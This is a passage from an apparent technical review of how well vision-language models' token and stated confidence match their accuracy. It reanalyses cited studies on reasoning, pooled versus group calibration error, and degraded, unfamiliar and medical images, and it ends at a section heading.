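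Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA questions by blanking out every mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning and recomputing the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.48, whereas blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence for the explanation on OK-VQA. The test was less conclusive on MathVista because blanking out random tokens also did a lot of harm, perhaps by breaking up calculations.

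The length of the reasoning does not explain the effect, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. The effect does not depend on prompting either. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being told to, most token-based scores were even worse at ranking answers, and on MathVista some were slightly worse than random.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

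Xuan and colleagues found that models trained to reason tend to have better calibrated stated confidence. This is compatible with the results above, because reasoning can push the token probability towards 1 without similarly changing the number the model writes out.

The yes/no self-report is the later study's closest measure to stated confidence. Reasoning lowered its ECE for all four models on MathVista and MMMU-Pro but raised it for all four on OK-VQA, where reasoning also made every model less accurate. Four of the five benchmarks in the 2025 study involve a lot of reasoning, so one would expect calibration to improve there.

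Some of that improvement also comes from accuracy alone. Kimi-VL-A3B has an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version had a lower ECE (0.433 against 0.492), but its accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher, which is enough to account for the whole difference. On the factual questions of Visual SimpleQA, the reasoning version had the higher ECE (0.476 against 0.421). The comparison between o1 and GPT-4.1 favours reasoning more, since o1 did better on all five benchmarks, but these are separate models that may differ in many other ways.

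The two studies' results also conflict on how hard MathVista is. In the 2025 study, no model, including o3, got more than 50% of it right. In the tests by Welch and colleagues, the small Qwen3-VL-8B got 64% without reasoning and 70% with it. A small model scoring higher than o3 suggests that the earlier study marked some correct answers as wrong. If so, its MathVista figures exaggerate the overconfidence of every model, including o3.

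### Token confidence against stated confidence

Dang and colleagues compared token and stated confidence on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested five open models along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and had the models give only an option label, without reasoning. The table shows ECE for four of the seven models on MMBench, a fairly easy general test, and on the harder MMStar.

| Model | MMBench, token | MMBench, stated | MMStar, token | MMStar, stated |
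|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.201 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.044 | 0.376 | 0.123 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4o | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.284 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.437 | 0.191 |

On these two benchmarks, token confidence was better calibrated for all five open models, and stated confidence was better calibrated for both GPT models. But token confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a higher AUROC for all seven models on both benchmarks. For GPT-4o on MMBench, the AUROC was 0.91 for token confidence and 0.70 for stated confidence. Token probabilities are therefore the better guide to which GPT-4o answers to check, even though its stated confidence is closer to its accuracy.

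On MMMU-Pro, the hardest of the six benchmarks, the order reversed for at least four of the open models, and stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than token confidence did. Their stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.78, and their token confidence between 0.32 and 0.57. GPT-4o's stated confidence was misleading there, since about 81% of its most confident answers were wrong, compared with 67% of all its answers.

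Two of this study's more striking results need a different interpretation from the one it gives. The study describes Qwen2.5-VL-7B as severely overconfident on MMBench, where the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.376. But the study's ranking figures imply that the model got about 88% of the questions right, so at least 0.25 of the ECE must come from confidence that was too low. Qwen3-VL-8B was also underconfident on CLEVR. One possible cause of the low confidence is that the study assigned a confidence of 50% to any response without a readable number.

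The other result is a token ECE of 0.549 for GPT-4o on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task, but their figures imply an accuracy of about 21% for GPT-4o in that run and 82% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o would have done about as well by guessing among four options, so an error in how its answers were read or matched seems more likely than difficulty with diagrams.

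A model whose token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions may be poorly calibrated on open ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 open questions about photographs. The model's token confidence was close to 0.999 on nearly every answer, but its accuracy was 55.6%. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was underconfident when writing captions, with an ECE of 0.431. That figure depends heavily on counting a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference, and on measuring confidence from the token probabilities of whole sentences.

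### The best method depends on the answer

Seifi and colleagues compared training-free methods of estimating confidence on twelve open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of answer length, they asked the same 218 questions twice, once for a brief answer and once for a detailed one. With detailed answers, the AUROC of the best token-based score fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(true), which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The best sampling method, which measures how much ten answers agree in meaning, had the highest AUROC in both cases, at 0.81 for brief answers and 0.75 for detailed ones.

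Question format also affects how well each confidence method works. On MMMU's multiple-choice questions, token-based scores had the highest AUROC (0.72). The best sampling method reached only 0.68 because the sampled answers were often all the same option.

P(true) was the only method that clearly improved with model size. Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for 2B models to 0.75 for models with at least 26B parameters. On long answers from these larger models, it overtook sampling (0.76 vs. 0.72) with about a fifth of the computation.

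Based on these findings, Seifi and colleagues devised a rule that uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. The rule also flags any question to which the model answers "unknown" when given that option. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best single method, which needs almost four times as much computation.

The study provides less evidence about calibration than about ranking. Before any correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 for stated confidence and 0.25 for P(true). The models gave the maximum confidence in 80.7% of the responses that contained a readable number, and 9.6% of responses had no such number. After recalibration on a mixture of benchmarks, every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, as did a constant prediction of the overall error rate. The constant's ECE was not zero, probably because accuracy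 varied so much between benchmarks, from 46% on MMMU to 85% on ScienceQA.

A more informative measure for practical use is the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 20%. With the best single method, models could answer an average of 51% of short-answer questions, 65% of questions with sentence-length answers and 36% of questions with long answers. A method that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would let the same models answer 78%, 86% and 70%.

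### Medical images

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of four small models on 1,179 closed questions from three sets of medical images. Two of the models, LLaVA-Med and MedVLM-R1, are specialised in medicine, and the other two, LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo, are general models.

The study also tried to correct the model's confidence with a series of prompts. The first prompt warns the model that it will be punished for a wrong answer given with high confidence. The next challenges the answer and asks the model to defend it. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, then reads the question, answer, stated confidence and defence, and assigns a new confidence without seeing the image.

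| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.495 | 0.551 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Molmo | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.496 | 0.593 |

ECE fell by about 40% on average, but AUROC stayed close to chance. The correction mostly brought confidence nearer to average accuracy, so a doctor would still learn little from the confidence scores about which answers to doubt. The warning by itself lowered ECE slightly for LLaVA-Med and raised it for the other three models. Challenging the answer generally helped more than asking for an explanation.

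LLaVA-Med was much worse calibrated than Molmo, and based on this, Du and colleagues suggest that specialised medical training may harm calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest ECE of the four models in their table, which gives reason to doubt that explanation.

### Newer models

Most of these models are old as of December 2026. Vendors have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and o4-mini. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and the four medical test models are at least a generation behind. The most recent models in the six studies are Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 (open) and GPT-5 (closed).

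The evidence on GPT-5 comes from a single comparison by Dang and colleagues, in which the stated confidence of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.05 on MMBench. That error is low, but MMBench is an easy test. GPT-4o answered roughly 89% of it correctly, and a model with that accuracy could get an ECE of 0.04 by stating 93% confidence every time. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.06 on MMBench and 0.22 on MMStar, so GPT-5's result is weak evidence of how well calibrated it would be on harder questions.

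The results for o3 show that a multimodal model can be close to calibrated on difficult material. The six studies did not test whether its successors or current models from other vendors are also close to calibrated.

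## Why can a low average error conceal badly calibrated groups?

o3 had a low ECE on MMMU-Pro (0.047), but it may not have been well calibrated in every academic subject. It could have been overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others and still had a low ECE, because errors of opposite sign cancel when they fall in the same confidence bin.

### How the gaps of groups combine

Suppose every answer in a test belongs to exactly one group, such as photographs or charts. Pooled ECE is ECE computed on all answers together, and group ECE is ECE computed on one group's answers, using the same confidence bins. Bin b holds n_b answers, of which n_gb come from group g. The signed gap (accuracy minus average confidence) of those n_gb answers is d_gb. A bin's accuracy and its average confidence are both weighted averages of the groups' values, so the same is true of its gap:

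pooled gap in bin b = Σ_g (n_gb / n_b) × d_gb

Pooled ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap and weights it by n_b / N, where N is the total number of answers:

pooled ECE = Σ_b | Σ_g (n_gb / N) × d_gb |

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

pooled ECE ≤ Σ_b Σ_g (n_gb / N) × |d_gb| = Σ_g (N_g / N) × ECE_g

where N_g is the number of answers in group g. The right-hand side is the average of the group ECEs, weighted by group size. Pooled ECE equals this average if no bin contains groups with gaps of opposite sign. Otherwise it is smaller, and it can be zero even if every group is miscalibrated.

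The inequality depends on all groups sharing the same bins. If each group gets its own equal-mass bins, errors that the pooled bins would have kept apart can fall into one wide bin and cancel, and the inequality can fail.

*Fair Spatial Indexing* (Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2023) proves a version of this result with a single bin per group, for classifiers that score people in different neighbourhoods. It also proves that splitting the neighbourhoods further never lowers the weighted average error. But even a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 has an average error of 0.32 if each answer is its own group, because the 80% of answers that are right are off by 0.20 and the 20% that are wrong are off by 0.80. A higher error after splitting therefore does not by itself show that the groups differ.

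### Cancellation

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about photographs and 500 about charts, all with a confidence of 0.80. It gets 475 of the photograph questions right (an accuracy of 0.95) and 325 of the chart questions (0.65). Overall, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right (an accuracy of 0.80), so the pooled ECE is 0. But each group has an ECE of 0.15, because the model is underconfident by 0.15 on photographs and overconfident by the same amount on charts.

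Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, argue that average calibration is of little use to someone who asks a text-only model about one topic, because that person wants to know how often answers on that topic are right. Their example uses the same confidence and accuracies as the example with images, in which someone who only asks about charts gets a wrong answer 35% of the time, when the confidence suggests 20%.

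### Dilution

A small group can be badly calibrated without affecting pooled ECE much, even if no other group's error offsets its own. Suppose a model answers 950 questions about photographs and 50 about handwritten notes, all with confidence 0.90. It gets 855 of the photograph questions right (90%) but only 20 of the questions about notes (40%). Overall accuracy is 0.875 and pooled ECE is 0.025, although confidence on handwritten notes is 0.50 too high.

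The size-weighted average of the group ECEs is also 0.025 (0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.50). Reporting that average would have revealed the cancellation between photographs and charts, but here it hides the smaller group's error of 0.50, so one has to look at each group separately. A group that makes up 2% of a test can add at most 0.02 to pooled ECE, so a pooled ECE of 0.02 puts no limit on the error in that group.

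*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, notes that an ECE of 0.05 can come from moderate errors at all confidence levels or from a small cluster of very confident wrong answers. But a calibrated model also gets 5% of its answers at 0.95 confidence wrong, and collecting those answers afterwards produces a "group" with an accuracy of 0. Such a cluster is evidence of miscalibration only if its answers share a property that one could know before marking them, such as the type of question.

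### Pooling answers or averaging benchmarks

Many papers summarise a model's calibration by computing ECE on each benchmark and averaging the results. Each ECE score already uses absolute values, so overconfidence on one benchmark can't cancel underconfidence on another, though errors can still cancel within a benchmark.

The average of the groups' calibration errors is easy to confuse with the calibration error of the pooled answers. In another example from Manggala and colleagues, two people each ask a model two questions, and it gives all four answers a confidence of 0.8. Both answers to one person are wrong, an error of 0.8, and both answers to the other are right, an error of 0.2. Manggala and colleagues average these two errors to get an average calibration error of 0.5 for the model. Pooling the four answers gives an accuracy of 0.5 at a confidence of 0.8, so pooled ECE is 0.3.

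Averaging over benchmarks still dilutes. Nine benchmarks with an ECE of 0.02 and one with 0.50 average 0.068. The result also depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose, as the two small models that Erol tested on questions about photographs (VQAv2) and on captions (COCO) illustrate:

| Model | VQAv2 ECE | COCO ECE | Average of the two | Pooled, with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
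| SmolVLM2-500M | 0.228 (overconfident) | 0.431 (underconfident) | 0.33 | between 0.10 and 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.443 (overconfident) | 0.087 (overconfident) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The last two columns follow from Erol's figures, assuming that SmolVLM2's calibration errors on each benchmark were all in the direction shown. Its pooled ECE would depend on how often its confidence fell in the same bins on both benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was in the top bin for every answer, and it was overconfident on both benchmarks, so pooling them gives the same ECE as averaging.

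Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lower average here, but a suite with three question-answering sets like VQAv2 for every captioning set like COCO would reverse the order, with averages of 0.28 for SmolVLM2 and 0.35 for Qwen. Erol's lenient marking of captions also affects these numbers. Adding easy or hard sets to a suite can also change whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident overall. The language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) were consistently underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, where they did very well, and on another task their overconfidence grew with difficulty.

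### IsoBench

Cancellation and dilution both occur in real multimodal models. *IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,887 problems from four domains. In the 896 mathematics problems, the model answers questions about plots of functions, such as whether a function is even or odd. In the 457 games problems, it sees a chess position and must identify the winner or the best move. The other two domains are graph algorithms (384 problems) and physics and chemistry (150).

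Xuan and colleagues measured the ECE of stated confidence in each domain and over the whole benchmark. The table shows five of their 14 models with image input. The size-weighted averages are calculated from each domain's ECE and number of problems.

| Model | Mathematics | Games | Science | Algorithms | Size-weighted average | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.088 | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.034 | 0.095 | 0.037 |
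| o4-mini | 0.054 | 0.283 | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.113 | 0.110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.111 | 0.520 | 0.081 | 0.165 | 0.219 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.353 | 0.724 | 0.146 | 0.376 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.377 | 0.695 | 0.155 | 0.526 | 0.467 | 0.467 |

The last column is almost certainly pooled. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the published overall ECE is 0.467, while the plain mean of the four domains is 0.438. Its overall accuracy of 47.7% also matches the size-weighted average of its domain accuracies, not their plain mean of 51.1%. One of the 14 models, Skywork-R1V-38B, has an overall ECE slightly above its size-weighted average (0.407 against 0.403), which the inequality rules out if both figures use the same answers and bins. A few missing answers would be enough to explain this.

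o3 is the clear case of cancellation. Its ECE over all problems is 0.037, but it is at least twice as large in three of the four domains, and the size-weighted average is 0.095. The missing 0.058 must have cancelled between domains, with 0.029 on each side. Science and algorithms together contribute only 0.014 to the weighted average, so mathematics and games must have had errors of opposite sign in some of the same bins.

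The published figures don't show whether the calibration errors reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, but the most likely combination is overconfidence on chess and underconfidence on mathematics. When o3 received the mathematics problems as text, it got 99.3% right with an ECE of 0.075. Nearly all of that error must have been underconfidence, because only 0.7% of the answers were wrong.

The result also held when Xuan and colleagues prompted o3 in a second turn to reconsider its answer and then state its confidence. Its ECE over all problems was 0.046, while the size-weighted average of its domain ECEs was 0.100.

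GPT-4.1 shows almost no cancellation, since 0.216 is very close to 0.219. Its overall ECE still doesn't describe any domain well, because it is more than twice the ECE in science and less than half the ECE in games. The model would be far worse calibrated on chess positions than the overall figure suggests, and better calibrated on physics diagrams.

The games domain combines 257 problems about who won with 200 puzzles about the best move. According to Xuan and colleagues, the leading models solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles. GPT-4.1 got 45.4% of the games problems right, with a calibration error of 0.52. If it was overconfident throughout, as its other results suggest, its average confidence was about 0.97. Even if it gave every answer about the winner a confidence of 1, its average confidence on the puzzles must have been at least 0.94. Its calibration error on the puzzles would then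 be above 0.8, compared with 0.52 for games and 0.22 for the whole benchmark.

### The same problems as images and as text

The text version of an IsoBench problem might be the formula for a plotted function or the list of moves in a chess game. For 12 of the 14 models, overall ECE was higher with images than with text. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B had 0.431 with images and 0.200 with text.

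The difference was very large in mathematics. Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 99.1% of the problems right when they were presented as text and 60.3% when they were presented as images, and its ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.353. Its average confidence apparently fell only from about 0.99 to about 0.96. On a benchmark that mixed formulas and plots, the ECE would be somewhere in between, depending on the share of each.

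The image and text versions of a problem are not always equally informative. In the text version of a chess game, the list of moves can end with the checkmate symbol, which reveals the winner. Some of the difference in games may therefore arise because the text problems are easier. GPT-4.1 was still badly calibrated on both versions of chess, with an ECE of 0.520 for images and 0.460 for text.

o3 seems to be an exception, with an overall ECE of 0.037 for images and 0.081 for text. But the size-weighted averages of its domain ECEs are 0.095 for images and 0.088 for text. Its apparent advantage on images comes entirely from cancellation between domains.

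### Errors that vary with an input feature

Calibration can vary gradually with a number, such as a patient's age or the length of a text, as well as between separate categories. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2022) propose a measure called VECE, which has the same formula as ECE but bins inputs by such a variable instead of by confidence. Each bin might then hold patients of similar age.

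Kelly and Smyth's main example is a neural network that predicts heart disease from patient records, tested on 15,000 patients. After a standard recalibration, its ECE was 0.74% and its reliability curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal. They then plotted the network's actual error rate by age, alongside the error rate implied by its confidence. The network was overconfident for older patients and underconfident by up to about five percentage points for younger ones. At age 45, for example, accuracy was about 79% and average confidence about 76%. VECE for age was 2.04%, nearly three times the ECE.

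Kelly and Smyth found that a low average error concealed larger errors at some ages in a network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Before recalibration, the network was close to 100% confident at every age, and both ECE and VECE were 20.67%. Recalibration cut ECE to 1.65% but VECE only to 9.59%. The network's confidence was now lower but still nearly the same at all ages, although its error rate was highest around age 50. It was therefore overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and underconfident for everyone else, and at the worst age its confidence was off by 23 percentage points. Recalibrating separately for different age ranges lowered VECE to 2.11%, with an ECE of 1.64%.

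Kelly and Smyth also prove how far apart the two measures can be. For a classifier with K classes, ECE can be 0 while VECE is 0.5 − 1/(2K). With four classes, this happens if the classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.625 but is always right on half of the inputs and guesses at random on the rest. Accuracy is 1 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, so confidence is off by 0.375 on each. For free-text answers, accuracy in a group can be 0, so VECE can reach 0.5.

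A low VECE can also conceal miscalibration, because VECE doesn't separate answers by confidence. Within one age range, overconfidence on the most confident answers can cancel underconfidence on the rest. After recalibration, a text classifier for Yelp reviews had an ECE of 1.73% but a VECE for review length of only 0.37%. VECE therefore can't replace ECE, and a low VECE for one variable doesn't guarantee a low VECE for another.

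ECE and VECE are equal if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and at every value of the variable, or underconfident at all of them. This is why they agreed before recalibration in the census example. There is more reason to check for cancellation when calibration looks good on average than when it is uniformly bad. For example, among the 14 models on IsoBench, o3 had both the lowest overall ECE and by far the most cancellation.

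### When the average is enough

Pooled calibration adequately describes each group if the groups have similar gaps between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. Calibration error was mostly uniform across inputs for some model-benchmark pairs, but others had pronounced regions of overconfidence and underconfidence.

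A predictor can be about equally well calibrated for most groups and still be badly calibrated for one. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a program that estimates from the first steps of a coding agent's run whether the run will succeed. The groups were ten agents, and the program scored each one without having been trained on it. After a correction for how often each agent succeeds, the calibration gaps of two agents typically differed by only 0.018. But for GPT-5 mini, confidence in success was too high by about 0.14, so a single overall check of the predictor would have been misleading for that agent.

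The average is also enough for decisions that depend only on a total. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,000 answers its staff must correct. In the example with photographs and charts, the confidence of 0.80 implies 200 wrong answers, and there are 200. The estimate is correct because the large errors within the two groups cancel out.

Calibration errors within groups can affect the overall average as soon as the mix of questions changes. If charts make up 80% of next month's questions instead of half, overall accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.71. The model still gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, but the company should expect 290 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 200.

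## For which kinds of question and image does confidence fail most?

All five models compared above had a larger calibration error on chess positions than on the other three IsoBench domains. Other studies measure confidence on very dark photographs, unfamiliar varieties of familiar things, medical images from new sources and counting questions. These studies use different models and kinds of confidence, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

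A model can become overconfident on a group of inputs because its accuracy falls while its confidence stays about the same, or because its confidence rises. If a user accepts only answers above a confidence cut-off, unfamiliar inputs pass about as often as familiar ones in the first case and more often in the second. Dark images, unfamiliar varieties and medical images from new sources mostly fit the first pattern. The clearest example of the second is fine-tuned CLIP, an older kind of model, on classes far from those in its training. The counting studies don't report enough to show which pattern they fit.

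### Dark, blurred and noisy images

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) asked two small open models to pick the right dish from four options for each of 100 photographs of food. It then repeated the test with the photographs damaged in six ways (compression, motion blur, darkness, glare, rotation and lost resolution), each at three strengths.

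Most of the image damage had little effect on accuracy. Qwen2-VL-2B got 99% of the clean photographs right and at least 87% in every other condition except the darkest, where brightness was cut to 15% and noise was added. There it got 22%, which is no better than guessing. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03, to 0.87, for an ECE of 0.650. Its token confidence fell by 0.06, for an ECE of 0.606. The other model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42% accuracy, while its token confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84.

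Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, so the model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs and extremely overconfident on dark ones. This makes it risky to apply a single correction to both. When Ferdous fitted temperature scaling to the clean photographs and applied it to every condition, ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on the clean photographs but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest. Ferdous's explanation is that rescaling can't add information to a nearly constant score. A more direct reason is that the fitted temperature of 0.5 raises a confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98, when confidence on the dark photographs should have been lowered.

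The claim in the paper's title is based on AUROC. On clean photographs, token confidence scored 0.92 and stated confidence 0.49, but only one of the 100 answers was wrong. There was also only one wrong answer in each of the three other conditions where Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust. The five conditions with 7 to 13 wrong answers are better evidence. In these, token confidence scored between 0.85 and 0.96 and stated confidence between 0.50 and 0.69, so token confidence is probably the better guide when the damage is moderate. On the darkest photographs, where 78 answers were wrong, token confidence scored 0.62 and stated confidence 0.68, so neither would be much use.

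Larger models of an earlier generation showed a similar pattern. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested the stated confidence of GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with added noise, blur or compression. On 36 easy questions, every model's average confidence was above its accuracy at every level of damage. On 29 hard questions, ECE rose steadily as the damage got worse. In one example, GPT-4V correctly answered with 95% confidence that a sheep had a tag on its ear. With some noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

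The three models sometimes refused to answer when an image was badly damaged, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left those cases out of both accuracy and ECE. Refusing is often the right response to an unreadable image. The four-option format in Ferdous's study didn't allow refusals, so Ferdous's results may overstate how badly a model would behave if it could decline. In the fog study, Qwen3-VL-2B usually picked "too unclear" for blank images when that was an option.

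### Unfamiliar varieties of familiar things

A photograph of an unusual fungus can be sharp, so its quality gives no sign that the answer may be wrong. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied this case with image classifiers, not multimodal models. They trained the classifiers to name broad categories such as "dog" or "fungus", then tested them on varieties missing from the training images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, one of five network designs.

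| Test set | Accuracy, familiar → new varieties | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91% → 61% | 0.93 → 0.82 | 0.025 → 0.217 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89% → 57% | 0.93 → 0.84 | 0.045 → 0.276 |
| BREEDS, man-made objects | 84% → 45% | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.044 → 0.265 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 76% → 64% | 0.87 → 0.83 | 0.103 → 0.193 |

Confidence did fall, but by much less than accuracy. To see whether this happens whenever a classifier loses accuracy, Su and colleagues damaged images of the familiar varieties until accuracy had fallen by the same amount. Averaged over the four test sets, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points in both cases, while confidence fell by 17.3 points on the damaged images and 9.9 on the new varieties. ResNet-50 was overconfident on both, but more so on the new varieties, whose images looked normal.

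Overconfidence was worst in categories with few varieties in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between the number of training varieties and overconfidence across the 25 ImageNet categories. Confidence stayed well calibrated on new breeds of dog, a category with 117 varieties. A further experiment suggests that having few varieties is a cause of the overconfidence. With the number of training images per category held fixed, training on four varieties instead of one reduced the rise in ECE on new varieties from 31 points to 23.

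The usual remedies helped only a little. Temperature scaling fitted to familiar varieties lowered ResNet-50's ECE on new ImageNet varieties from 0.217 to 0.178. Low confidence was also a poor signal that an image showed a new variety. On ImageNet and BREEDS, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of images of familiar varieties flagged only 12% to 16% of images of new ones.

These results may not carry over to multimodal models, and Su and colleagues list this as an open question. Their only relevant finding is that ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2 when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Multimodal models learn from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, so the problem may be smaller for them, but it probably won't disappear.

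### Medical images

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic comparison of image types, ran more than 1,638 experiments with eight models on retinal photographs, microscope slides of tissue and chest X-rays. All eight are CLIP-style models, so the results don't directly describe models that write answers. Four are general CLIP models, and the other four (PLIP, QuiltNet, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP) were trained on medical images and text.

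The researchers adapted each model by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged but replaces the fixed words around a label, such as "a photo of a", with vectors learned from a few labelled images. They then tested each model on images from the same source as the training images and on images from other sources. The table shows results for the four medical models, each on two image types, with no further correction.

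| Model | Image type | Accuracy, same source → other sources | ECE, same source → other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | Retina | 68% → 55% | 0.034 → 0.128 |
| PLIP | Tissue | 85% → 53% | 0.070 → 0.186 |
| QuiltNet | Retina | 67% → 40% | 0.035 → 0.154 |
| QuiltNet | Tissue | 87% → 46% | 0.062 → 0.282 |
| MedCLIP | Retina | 60% → 53% | 0.067 → 0.240 |
| MedCLIP | X-ray | 66% → 79% | 0.240 → 0.290 |
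| BioMedCLIP | Retina | 67% → 59% | 0.039 → 0.151 |
| BioMedCLIP | X-ray | 74% → 75% | 0.078 → 0.090 |

All four models were better calibrated on retinal images than on tissue slides from the same source, even PLIP and QuiltNet, which were trained on tissue slides and were much more accurate on them. The two X-ray results differ by a factor of three, so the model matters as much as the image type.

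ECE was higher on images from new sources in all twelve combinations of model and image type that the study summarises. It rose most for a general CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on retinal images, from 0.044 to 0.337, while accuracy fell from 69% to 33%. The model's average confidence seems to have barely changed. The figures imply that it was between 0.65 and 0.74 on the familiar source and, if the model was overconfident throughout, about 0.67 on the new sources.

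MedCLIP on X-rays is an exception because its accuracy and ECE both rose. Some of its ECE of 0.290 must come from underconfidence, because 79% of its answers were right.

On familiar sources, most models were underconfident, but PLIP and QuiltNet tended to be overconfident on tissue. Sharifdeen and colleagues designed a training penalty to correct underconfidence, and it gave the lowest ECE in ten of the twelve combinations with familiar sources. In the other two, the overconfident tissue models, it raised ECE from 0.070 to 0.099 and from 0.062 to 0.086.

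A calibration method's performance on the original source also barely predicted its performance on new sources. The researchers ranked seven methods by ECE on the original source and again on each new one. Over 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06.

### Classes left out of fine-tuning

Prompt tuning can also raise confidence on the wrong classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tuned CLIP on some of the classes in each dataset. Across seven tuning methods and eleven datasets, the tuned models tended to be underconfident on those classes and overconfident on the rest.

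The likely reason is that prompt tuning moves the label vectors of new classes away from those of the trained classes. On a dataset of car models, Wang and colleagues found that the farther a new class was from the trained ones, the higher the model's average confidence and the worse its overconfidence. Accepting only answers above a confidence cut-off would therefore favour the classes farthest from the trained ones, where overconfidence is worst.

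Standard recalibration made this worse. On ImageNet, temperature scaling fitted to the trained classes reduced their ECE from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised the new classes' ECE from 1.59% to 3.90%. The new classes were better calibrated than the trained ones before the correction, so overconfidence on new classes isn't inevitable. As with the dark photographs, a correction for underconfidence on familiar inputs also raised confidence on inputs where it was already high enough.

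Wang and colleagues proposed a correction that depends on distance. For each new class, it compares the label's closeness to the trained classes before and after tuning:

γ = exp(−d_after) / exp(−d_before)

Here d is the average distance from the label's vector to its nearest neighbours among the trained classes. The method multiplies the model's raw scores by the γ of the predicted class. For example, if tuning increases the predicted label's d from 0.5 to 0.8, γ is about 0.74. In a choice between two labels, this lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.90. The method needs only the names of the new classes, not images of them. With CoOp, a widely used form of prompt tuning, it reduced ECE on new classes by an average of 6.84%, which appears to mean percentage points.

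Later methods change the tuning itself. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two penalties to the training objective. One controls the margin between the scores of the correct class and its strongest competitor. The other matches moments (summary statistics such as means and variances). In a test on new classes, using both penalties gave an ECE of 4.48% and an accuracy of 75.63%.

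*M-PFT* (2026) also uses two penalties, and its results show a trade-off between trained and new classes. Without the second penalty, ECE averaged 0.83% on trained classes and 3.29% on new ones across three datasets. With it at a moderate strength, the averages were 1.00% and 1.90%. The improvement on new classes seems well worth the small loss on trained ones, although the version without the second penalty would have looked better in a test on trained classes alone.

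### Counting and hidden objects

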